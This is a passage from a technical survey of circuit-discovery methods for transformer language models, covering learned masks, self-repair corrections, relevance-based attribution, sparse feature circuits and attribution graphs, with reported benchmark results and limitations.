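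On IOI, uniform gradient sampling found a 385-edge circuit with a KL divergence of 0.220 when corrupted activations replaced the missing edges. The smallest ACDC circuit that did about as well had roughly twice as many edges. Uniform gradient sampling also beat hard concrete masks, ACDC and EAP at every circuit size on both IOI and the year task. Both mask methods can also learn the constants for optimal ablation while they learn the masks, which ACDC and EAP cannot do.

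### Scoring first, training second

Training masks takes much longer than computing gradient scores, so some researchers use the scores to narrow the search before training. Hybrid attribution and pruning, or HAP (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025, *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*), first runs EAP with a generous cut-off that discards only the lowest-scoring edges, then runs Edge Pruning on the rest.

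The generous cut-off helps keep heads that work through other heads. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit only steer the attention of the name movers, and EAP gave them low scores. At 94% sparsity, EAP alone dropped some of them, while HAP kept all four (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). HAP found its circuit in 1,579 seconds, with a KL divergence of 0.188. Edge Pruning alone took 2,921 seconds and reached 0.190.

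In this comparison, HAP keeps heads that EAP loses, but there is no evidence that Edge Pruning alone would have lost them, so the demonstrated gain over Edge Pruning is speed. Gu and colleagues tested only IOI on GPT-2 small and did not tune the cut-off.

Mondorf and colleagues use scores to initialize the masks, without discarding any edges beforehand. They rank the edges within each layer by absolute EAP-IG score and convert the ranks into probabilities of being kept, scaled so that the average matches a chosen starting sparsity. They set each edge's log α to the value that gives its probability, then run Edge Pruning for 1,000 steps.

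Trained masks have no sign, so they don't show whether an edge helps or hurts. To recover the sign, the team either reused the sign from EAP-IG or took the gradient of a metric with respect to the trained mask, whichever did better on validation data.

On the competition's private test data, this raised average faithfulness from 1.59 for EAP-IG to 1.75. All of the gain came from GPT-2 small on IOI, where the score rose from 1.89 to 2.37. The scores on the two Qwen tasks changed by no more than 0.02, and the average distance from the full model got slightly worse, from 0.03 to 0.04. The team had searched over ten settings for each combination of model and task, including four learning rates and two target sparsities.

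### One ranking for every circuit size

The need for tuning is a general weakness of learned masks, and a mask trained for one sparsity gives a circuit of only one size. Matryoshka Attribution (Arora et al., 2026) replaces the separate masks for each size with one score per component. The method is named after nested Russian dolls because its circuit of 100 components contains its circuit of 50.

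Requiring smaller circuits to be nested inside larger ones may lose little. When Arora and colleagues trained separate hard concrete masks at several sparsities, on average 90% of the components in a smaller circuit also appeared in the larger one.

All the scores S start at 0. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Draw a budget k at random between 1 and N − 1, where N is the number of components.
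2. Find the shift c for which the masks σ(S_i + c) add up to exactly k.
3. Run the model with each component blended between its own value and its corrupted value according to its mask.
4. Compute the loss, which here is minus the logit difference, and update the scores from its gradient.

The second step is the sigmoid top-k mask, which adds the same shift to every score before applying the sigmoid, so that the masks add up to k. If three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, then for k = 1 the shift is about −1.11, and the masks are σ(0.89) = 0.71, σ(−1.11) = 0.25 and σ(−3.11) = 0.04. For k = 2, the shift is about 1.11, and the masks rise to 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Increasing k raises every mask but doesn't change their order.

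The budget fixes the total, so no sparsity loss is needed. The components compete because raising one score lowers the shift, which shrinks all the other masks. This competition proved important, as average faithfulness for node circuits fell from 2.06 to 1.39 on the benchmark's validation data when Arora and colleagues ignored the shift's effect in the backward pass.

The first training step is closely related to integrated gradients. All scores are still 0, so every component has the same mask, t = k/N, and the whole model sits at one point between the corrupted run (t = 0) and the clean run (t = 1). The gradient of the loss with respect to the score of component i is

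t(1 − t) · (g_i(t) − average of g(t) over all components)

where g_i(t) is the component's own value minus its corrupted value, multiplied by the gradient at that point. This is the attribution patching formula, computed in the blended model. Averaging over random budgets means averaging over t, which gives integrated gradients with extra weight on the middle of the path. Subtracting the same average from every component doesn't affect the ranking.

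The equivalence holds on average over budgets, and only for plain gradient descent. Arora and colleagues normally use Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. With Adam's usual settings, the first step depends only on the sign of each gradient, not its size. This did no harm for heads or edges, but for single neurons they had to change a setting to make the size matter again.

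After the first step, the masks differ between components, and training no longer matches integrated gradients. The factor t(1 − t) becomes m(1 − m), where m is the component's own mask, so the largest updates go to components near the cut-off for the current budget. In the example with k = 1, the third component's factor is about a fifth of the first's. These later steps account for most of the method's advantage. A variant with learning switched off averaged 1.33 on the same benchmark, about the same as a sampled form of integrated gradients (1.31).

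The way the method draws k determines which circuits it learns best. If it draws k uniformly over GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, only about 1% of the steps train circuits of 325 edges or fewer, which are usually the interesting ones. Drawing k uniformly on a logarithmic scale raises that share to more than half. Arora and colleagues found that the logarithmic draw gave better small circuits but slightly lower average faithfulness, and they kept the uniform draw as the default.

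### Backups that hide the component they replace

Self-repair distorts the scores from any method that tests components one at a time. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a later backup head adds 2.8, but only when the first is corrupted. Corrupting the first head alone lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, and corrupting the backup alone has no effect, but corrupting both lowers it by 3. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and too many larger sets to test them all.

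*Slaying the Hydra* takes its title from the "Hydra effect", another name for self-repair, and measures the problem on the IOI circuit. With ordinary patching, the name movers scored 0.14 and their backups 0.74, so a ranking by these scores would put the backups first. Self-repair explains the name movers' low score but not the backups' 0.74, which suggests that the backups already contribute to the task in a normal run.

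The remedy comes from philosophical work on causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken it, so by a simple test her throw made no difference. But if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as the cause.

For a language model, this means corrupting a set of components while pinning some later components to their values from the clean run, so that the later ones cannot compensate for the corruption. *Slaying the Hydra* calls the pinned components witnesses. In the toy example, pinning the backup at zero makes the first head's score 3. Nobody knows in advance which components to pin, so the method averages over random choices. With this score, the name movers in the IOI circuit rank above the backups, at 1.16 and 0.60, which reverses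 the earlier order.

Pinning also blocks legitimate routes. The S-inhibition heads affect the answer through the name movers, so corrupting the S-inhibition heads appears to do very little when the name movers are pinned.

Averaging over sets this way takes too many runs for a large model, so the paper also introduces JuntaLearner, which learns which sets are worth testing. Each attention head has a trainable score. At every step, the algorithm adds random noise to the scores and selects the k heads with the highest results. It corrupts those heads in the clean run, holds a chosen share of the later heads fixed (possibly none), and measures how far the logit difference falls. It then updates the scores to make damaging sets more likely. The forward pass either includes or excludes each head, and the backward pass uses a smooth approximation of that choice.

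The sets shrink during training, from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1 in GPT-2 small. Large sets can include both a head and its backup, and smaller sets then distinguish between the individual heads. The final ranking uses the gradients recorded during training, because Adam's rescaling removes most of the information about the size of each head's effect.

Matryoshka Attribution corrupts everything outside the circuit to find components that are sufficient for the behaviour. JuntaLearner instead looks for necessary components, by default corrupting the circuit itself. A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary if backup components outside it produce the behaviour when the circuit is corrupted.

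The evidence that JuntaLearner itself overcomes self-repair is weaker than the reversal in the IOI circuit suggests. The reversal comes from the averaged score rather than a trained ranking, and the default settings for all three models tested pin no heads. Pinning every eligible head lowered all of the paper's measures on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it made circuits more specific to their task but less faithful.

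Without pinning, the benefit has to come from corrupting heads in sets. Corrupting shrinking sets of heads did better than corrupting single heads throughout, but each estimated gain was smaller than one standard deviation of its uncertainty. Averaged over 15 combinations of model and task, the default version of JuntaLearner was within 0.01 of exact single-head patching on all three of the paper's measures. Versions tuned separately for each task did up to 0.07 better, but *Slaying the Hydra* chose them by their scores on those same measures.

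## Following contributions through the network: decomposition and relevance methods

Patching, gradient estimates and learned masks all measure how the output changes when a component carries different information. Decomposition and relevance methods mostly divide the computation in an ordinary run into contributions from its components. Every vector that a component reads from the residual stream is already a sum of earlier outputs, so it is easy to split. But attention multiplies its inputs together, and layer normalisation and activation functions are nonlinear, so there is no single correct way to split their outputs. Each method needs a rule for these steps, and the rule determines which components the method can detect.

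### Each vector's share of a sum

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use a graph whose nodes are states of the residual stream, one for each token position after each attention layer and each MLP block. An edge is a vector that goes into such a state. It can be an MLP block's output, the part of a head's output that comes from one token, or the previous state itself. If a state y is the sum of several vectors z_j, the score of each one depends on how close it lies to the sum:

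proximity(z_j) = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖z_j − y‖)

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. An edge's importance is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all the vectors in the sum. Suppose y = (4, 2) is the sum of (3, 1) and (1, 1). The proximities are 6 − 2 = 4 and 6 − 4 = 2, so the importances are two thirds and one third.

The search starts from the last state at the final token, keeps the incoming edges whose importance exceeds a threshold, and repeats this from every state it reaches. It needs one forward pass and no corrupted prompt. On 50 IOI prompts, it took 5 seconds, while ACDC took 8 minutes.

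In GPT-2 small, the routes for IOI consisted mostly of heads from the circuit found by hand, plus several others that were active on nearly every prompt. These extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names, so they probably help process most sentences. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual language models, also notes that the method tends to find more generic components and larger circuits than path patching.

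The method runs on any text, so Ferrando and Voita could also use it to study how Llama 2-7B processes web pages, code and arithmetic. The most important heads for addition were among the least important on web text.

These scores measure how much a component writes, so a head can score highly by writing a large vector that no later component uses. A vector that mainly cancels others scores zero. For example, if y = (4, 2) is the sum of (5, 1) and (−1, 1), the second vector scores zero, although it changed both entries. The method also treats attention weights as fixed, so it cannot show one head changing where another attends, as the S-inhibition heads do. On Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, its circuits did only a little better than random ones.

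### Carrying one component's signal forward

Contextual decomposition, a 2018 technique for recurrent networks, follows a chosen signal through the model. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, adapted it to transformers. The method splits every activation into a relevant part β, which stems from the component under study, and an irrelevant part γ. For an attention head, γ starts as the head's average output on a set of reference prompts, and β as the difference between its actual output and that average. Each operation then has its own rule:

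- A linear layer multiplies both parts by its weight matrix W and divides its constant term between them in proportion to |Wβ| and |Wγ|.
- An attention head multiplies the relevant key by the relevant query to get a relevant score. The softmax of these scores alone gives the relevant attention weights, which multiply the relevant values.
- Other functions follow the same principle: terms that depend only on β are relevant, and the rest of the activation is irrelevant.

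The two parts always add up to the real activation, and Hsu and colleagues describe the method as free of approximations. But the way it divides the activation is a convention. Suppose a key of 3 is split into a relevant 2 and an irrelevant 1, and a query of 4 into a relevant 1 and an irrelevant 3. Their product is 12, of which the rule counts only 2 × 1 = 2 as relevant. Yet removing the relevant parts would leave 1 × 3 = 3, a drop of 9.

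The attention rule also assigns little relevance to components that change where later heads attend. When an S-inhibition head changes a name mover's query, the value at "Mary" has no relevant part, so the relevant output from that position is zero. Hsu and colleagues still found three of the four S-inhibition heads when they traced the name movers' inputs, perhaps because the name movers also attend slightly to the final token.

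The search works backwards from the output. In each round, it carries every earlier head's signal forward to the current targets and compares the sizes of β and γ there. It adds the highest-scoring heads to the circuit, drops any whose removal improves the circuit, and makes the new heads the next targets. Each head takes about one forward pass per round, so the compute per round grows with the number of heads, not the number of edges.

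On IOI, the year task and docstring completion, the method recovered the heads of the manual circuits with an average ROC AUC of 0.97. ROC AUC is the probability that a random head from the manual circuit ranks above a random head from outside it. The method took seconds, while ACDC often took hours. EAP was about as fast and slightly less accurate on IOI and the year task. Hsu and colleagues also call their circuits 80% more faithful than random ones, but their test measures the share of random circuits that a circuit beats, not how much more faithful it is.

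The circuits contain only attention heads. The score ignores sign, so the method finds the negative name movers but does not identify them as negative. On docstring completion, the circuit chose the right variable name on 57% of the prompts that the full model always gets right. The method needs no matched pairs, but someone still has to choose the reference prompts. For IOI, these were the same kind of three-name sentences that Wang and colleagues used.

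### Replacing the gradient with a relevance signal

Layer-wise relevance propagation, a 2015 technique for explaining image classifiers, works in the opposite direction. It starts from the output score and passes it back layer by layer, using rules meant to keep the total constant. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, put this signal, ρ, in place of the gradient in attribution patching:

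score = (a′ − a) · ρ

The backward pass computes ρ much as it would a gradient, but holds some factors constant:

- In layer normalisation, the scaling factor is constant, which restores the effect of patches that lengthen or shorten the whole vector.
- GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1. The rule treats Φ(x) as constant.
- In attention, the weights are constant, so relevance passes only through the values.
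- Some newer models have gated MLP blocks, which multiply two functions of the same input. Here the rule halves the signal.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the attention rule but did not use it in their experiments, and for linear layers they chose a rule that matches the ordinary gradient. For GPT-2, RelP therefore amounts to attribution patching with two factors frozen.

Freezing Φ(x) in GELU(x) = xΦ(x) improves the estimate where the curve is flat. At x = −0.75, the slope is almost exactly zero. A patch that raises x to 1 changes the output by 1.01, but the gradient estimate is 0.001. With Φ(−0.75) = 0.227 held constant, the estimate is 0.227 × 1.75 = 0.40. This is still less than half the true change, because freezing Φ(x) is exact only when the patch sets x to zero.

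The table shows how well the estimates correlated with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in which the two names swap positions. Each cell gives the correlation for attribution patching first, then for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
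| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP improved most on MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models, including the first MLP block, where Nanda had found attribution patching unreliable. There was usually little room for improvement on attention outputs. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, even RelP's estimates were only moderately good. Correlation ignores scale, so a method that halved every effect would still have a correlation of 1.

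RelP needs no more passes through the model than attribution patching. In a test on sparse features, its circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. However, RelP requires choosing suitable rules for each architecture. The correlations reported for RelP also come from a single task.

### When attention compensates for itself

Rules for the backward pass can also address self-repair, which Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found inside single attention heads. Suppose two tokens hold the same information and a head divides its attention equally between them. Lowering one token's attention score shifts the weight to the other, and the output stays the same. Only lowering both scores has an effect. Let s_k be the attention weight on token k, and g_k the gradient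 of the model's output with respect to that weight. The gradient for the score of token j is

s_j · Σ_k s_k · (g_j − g_k)

This is close to zero whenever all the tokens with substantial weight have the same g.

GIM (gradient interaction modifications) flattens the attention weights during the backward pass by dividing the scores by 2 before the softmax. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, and g equal to 1, 1 and 0, the formula gives 0.0017 for the first token with the normal weights and 0.019 with the flattened weights.

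GIM also freezes the scaling factor in layer normalisation, as RelP does, and halves the gradient wherever attention or a gated MLP multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Edin and colleagues give an example with an input of 3, a query of 4 × 3 = 12 and a key of 5 × 3 = 15. Their product is 180, so setting the input to zero removes 180. The gradient estimate is 360 because it counts the full 180 once through the query and once through the key. GIM then scores edges with the EAP formula, using about the same amount of compute.

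Edin and colleagues detected this kind of self-repair in every input they examined, but correcting for it added little. They removed each modification in turn and ranked input tokens instead of circuit edges, using five models and six datasets. One measure was how much the model's prediction suffers without the highest-ranked tokens, so higher is better. Averaged over all 30 combinations, it was 0.67 for the full method, 0.66 without the flattening, 0.55 without the frozen scaling factor and 0.36 without the halving. On a second measure, which keeps only the highest-ranked tokens and where lower is better, flattening helped slightly more, improving the score from 0.32 to 0.29. Most of GIM's advantage therefore comes from the two modifications it borrows from earlier work.

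As a side effect, the halving favors edges that carry content over edges that steer attention. The gradient for a head's query passes back through two products, first weights times values and then queries times keys, so it shrinks to a quarter, while the gradient for a value shrinks only to a half. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is too coarse for a component that feeds only one of the two factors. They also assume that a change upstream always affects all the competing attention scores together, which may not hold. GIM still beat EAP-IG on average faithfulness in the benchmark, though the trained rankings of Arora and colleagues later did better.

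### Scoring whole paths

An edge's score combines the effects of every route that runs through it. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, short for Isolating Path Effects, score complete paths from the token vectors to the output. For a path through a, b and c, they compute how a's output would change and pass only that change along:

Δa = f_a(x′_a) − f_a(x_a)

Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b)

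Δc = f_c(x_c + Δb) − f_c(x_c)

Here f is the function a component computes, x is its normal input, and x′ is its input on the corrupted prompt. Adding Δc to the final sum gives the new logits. The change does not reach any component outside the path. A second version removes a's output instead of using a corrupted prompt, so Δa = −f_a(x_a).

There are too many paths to score each one. In GPT-2 small, a path can pass through one of 12 heads or none in each layer, and then through the MLP block or around it. That makes 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths in all, even without separating queries, keys and values. The search therefore starts at the output and extends a partial path backwards only if its score exceeds a threshold. This assumes that no complete path matters more than the partial path it extends. The assumption can fail because complete paths with large, opposite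 effects can cancel, leaving the partial path they extend with a small total effect.

On IOI, the search recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the manual circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. Neither figure accounts for unnecessary nodes or edges that the search included. On the benchmark, the version with corrupted prompts was among the best methods for GPT-2 small on IOI, but on Qwen-2.5 it did little better than a random ranking. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search covered too few edges in a model with more layers. A lower threshold would cover more edges but take longer.

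### Directions that paraphrases share

Spectral Circuit Analysis uses paraphrases in place of corrupted prompts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, expect differently worded versions of a prompt to produce gradients that agree on what matters for the task and differ in the rest. These are gradients with respect to the model's weights, not its activations. The method has three steps:

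1. Write five paraphrases for each of 100 prompts, and average the gradient of the task loss over the five.
2. For each layer, stack the 100 averages for the attention weights and, separately, for the MLP weights. Apply singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of a set of vectors, and keep enough directions to cover 95% of the total.
3. Score each head or MLP weight matrix by its share of these directions, adjusted for its size, and multiply by how closely the 100 gradients for that part of the layer agree in direction.

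On IOI in GPT-2 small, the ten highest-ranked heads were all in the manual circuit, although the average over three runs with different random seeds was 9.3 out of ten. Further down, the ranking missed heads that detect the repeated name. Its average precision, which is highest when all the circuit's heads come first, was 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for EAP and its variants and about 0.18 for a random order.

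Two simpler scores from the same gradients, one based on their size and one on their agreement, did worse across the twelve tasks, so the decomposition seems to help. The evidence that paraphrasing helps is weaker. Average precision stayed between 0.65 and 0.68 with 2 to 15 paraphrases and was highest with two, and no test used only one wording.

The method performed about as well as the EAP family on nine of the twelve tasks in GPT-2 small, but on only six in Pythia-160M. It still partly depends on contrasts, because its loss compares right answers with wrong ones. A run on GPT-2 small takes up to three minutes but needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and another 80 of temporary storage, mostly to hold the gradients of 84 million weights. Zhang and colleagues say that models with billions of parameters would need a modified version.

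## Searching over sparse features, with or without a chosen behaviour

Most of the searches described so far return attention heads, MLP blocks and the edges between them. These are hard to interpret because a single head or block usually does many unrelated things across ordinary text. Single neurons are often no easier. One explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons, so that each neuron takes part in several concepts.

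Sparse autoencoders try to undo this mixing. An autoencoder is a small network, trained separately from the language model, that rewrites an activation x as a sum:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and f is the strength of that feature on the current token. The term b is the same for every token, and ε is the error, the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises feature activity, so only a small share of the features are active on any one token. A transcoder is similar, but it takes an MLP block's input and predicts the block's output, so its features can replace the block's computation.

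### Features and errors as nodes

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used autoencoder features as the nodes of a circuit. They worked with Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, and trained autoencoders on the outputs of its attention layers and MLP blocks and on its residual stream. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions. Every feature at every token position is a node, and so is every error term, because the errors account for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. The search has four steps:

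1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and record all features and errors.
2. Estimate the effect of patching each node with integrated gradients, using ten points between its clean and corrupted values.
3. Keep the nodes whose average effect, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold.
4. Estimate the effect of each edge between these nodes and apply a second threshold.

An edge's score is the product of the change in the sender, the receiver's sensitivity to the sender, and the metric's sensitivity to the receiver. For edges from one layer's residual stream to the next, the method subtracts the part of the sender's effect that passes through the attention layer or MLP block in between, because other edges already cover those routes.

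On four kinds of subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for half. The comparison favours the features, because an error node is a whole vector and a neuron is a single number. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes of the residual stream, the circuits' performance fell sharply. It fell less when they removed those of the attention layers and MLP blocks. They measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, since earlier nodes mostly respond to particular words that may not recur in the test prompts.

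Human raters found the features easier to interpret than the neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave features from one of the agreement circuits an average of 62 and the corresponding neurons an average of 30. The raters were machine learning researchers, and Marks and colleagues note that a more random sample would probably vary more.

A circuit small enough to label by hand may explain only part of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues labelled an 86-node circuit for choosing the verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb should be singular. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause that separates it from the verb, and later ones promote the matching verb form. The circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

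### A second look at neurons

The neurons in that comparison were entries in the components' output vectors. In an MLP block, each of these entries mixes thousands of internal neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* instead uses the internal neurons as nodes. On the same agreement tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, this made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A likely reason is that the activation function acts separately on each internal neuron but not on each output entry, so training favours aligning concepts with individual internal neurons.

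Circuits of internal neurons found with integrated gradients were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. RelP, which replaces the gradient with a relevance signal, eliminated this difference. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all of the behaviour. Computing the scores took one backward pass instead of ten and did not require training an autoencoder.

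This result shows that neuron circuits can be as small as feature circuits, but not that they are as easy to read. Marks and colleagues' low ratings do not settle whether they are, because most of the neurons tested were output entries. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports small sets of neurons that encode intermediate steps, such as mapping a city to its state, and shows that changing these neurons changes the answer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that the neurons in a circuit vary widely between examples of one task, and its preliminary evidence suggests that using features does not solve this problem.

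### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, traced circuits in a modified copy of the model, one prompt at a time. They replaced the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

activations at layer ℓ: a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ · x^ℓ)

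predicted MLP output at layer ℓ: ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) · a^ℓ′, summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Because one feature can write to many layers, the graph does not need a chain of near-identical features to pass the same information along. In a comparison on one prompt, the average path from the input to the output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. However, if the original model does use such a chain, the shorter graph hides it.

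Ameisen and colleagues trained these transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which were limited to those the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

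Since that is too inaccurate for studying a particular answer, they build a local replacement model for each prompt. It adds the transcoder's error back at every layer, and it freezes the attention weights and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at their values from the original run. Its output then matches the original exactly. It is also linear between features, so the edge from an active feature s to a later feature t has a simple weight:

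A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

Here a_s is the activation of s, and w is the total strength of the linear routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If s has an activation of 3 and w is 0.4, s contributes 1.2 to the input of t. The contributions of all incoming edges add up to that input. Computing these weights requires neither a corrupted prompt nor the approximation behind attribution patching. However, the replacement is itself an approximation, and it may produce the right output by a different mechanism from the original model's.

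The graph's nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the possible output tokens. Even short prompts can produce millions of edges, so a pruning step keeps only the nodes and edges that strongly influence the output. It takes the absolute edge weights and scales those entering each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

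B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues measured the share of input to the important nodes that came from nodes still in the graph, excluding errors. This share was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default setting), and 0.58 with 27.

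Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and on to features that promote "Austin", as well as a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the first path, they suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model, which weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected those that promote naming a capital. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

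More systematic checks gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with each further layer. In the case studies, they usually tried an intervention at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

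Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. One cause of failure is error nodes, which have no incoming edges and no readable meaning. When a user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were errors, so the graph could not show why the model refused. The graphs also omit inactive features, even though their inactivity can matter. For example, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features that promote declining to answer.

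Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit-Tracer*, released a library for finding feature circuits, which people can also use through the website Neuronpedia.

### Explaining where the heads attend

Attribution graphs also fail to explain why attention heads attend to particular words, because the attention weights are frozen. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a direct edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but doesn't show why the heads attended to that word. Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph shows that the model copied the letter "B", but not how it identified B as the right option.

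Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. A head's query and key are linear functions of the residual stream at their positions. If autoencoders split both residual streams into features, the attention score (before the softmax) splits into pairs:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i · b_j · (W_Q u_i) · (W_K v_j) + terms for constants and errors

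Here a_i and u_i are the activation and direction of feature i at the query position, b_j and v_j are those of feature j at the key position, and W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. Sorting the pairs by size shows which combinations of features led the head to attend from the query position to the key position.

The researcher also needs to know which heads carried each edge. An edge in a transcoder graph may span many layers, and in each layer the signal can pass through any one of the heads or none. With 12 heads per layer, a signal that crosses five layers has 13⁵, or 371,293, possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers, so each route along an edge passes through at most one head. The drawback is that edges through MLP blocks are no longer linear and may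 hold only for the prompt in question.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that attended to "Sally" responded to names in general and more specifically to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues selected 3% to 10% of the model's heads and suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features only in their keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. Kamath and colleagues suspect they had to change so many heads because others compensated. When they froze the attention weights of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

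For the multiple-choice question, features that mark a correct answer attracted the heads to option B, and moving these features to another option changed the model's choice. Error nodes hid most of the earlier step of working out which answer is correct. The method explains each attention score separately, but the softmax makes positions compete for attention, so a researcher still has to check by hand why a head ignored the alternatives.

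Other methods study the same step without a full graph. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for low-dimensional signals that components write into tokens and that cause heads to attend to those tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) identifies features, attributes a head's attention scores to them, and measures how much of each score remains unexplained.

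### Connections that hold across prompts

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but some of its parts are the same for all prompts. Feature i of a cross-layer transcoder writes fixed vectors, and a later feature j reads along a fixed direction. Their product is a global weight V_ij, which can be computed without choosing a behaviour or prompt.

On their own, these weights are hard to interpret because millions of features share one residual stream. Two features can have a large weight by accident even if they are never active on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust each weight by how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

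adjusted weight = V_ij · E[a_i · a_j] / E[a_j]

E is the average over a large sample of text. A pair with a weight of 5 that is never active together gets an adjusted weight of 0. For a feature that promotes names of games, the adjustment removed many unrelated connections. But it can rank a tiny weight highly if the two features often occur together. And if one feature always prevents another from activating, they never occur together, so the adjustment removes that connection even though it matters. The weights also leave out everything that passes through attention heads.

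The clearest results came from restricting the features to a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100 and kept the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most connections between these features made sense. For example, features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" fed into features for sums ending in 5. Interventions on 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly agreed with these connections. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although last digits of 6 and 6 would give 92.

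*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) learns connections from data instead of reading them from a transcoder's weights. Its method, CircuitLasso, records autoencoder features on many prompts and averages each feature over the tokens of a prompt, which discards their positions. It then fits a sparse matrix of weights between the features of each pair of consecutive layers, and another from the last layer to the prediction. A learned weight can reflect two features that merely occur together, so an intervention is needed to confirm that one affects the other.

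The CircuitLasso paper reports tests on 16 synthetic cases from InterpBench, a set of small transformers with known circuits. The linear version of CircuitLasso had a lower false-positive rate than EAP and EAP-IG, but missed edges made up most of the errors for all three methods.

### Letting the data define the behaviour

Someone who wants to discover unexpected mechanisms cannot start by choosing a task. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed instead grouping pieces of text by the gradient of the model's loss with respect to its weights. Two predictions belong together if a similar change to the weights would improve both.

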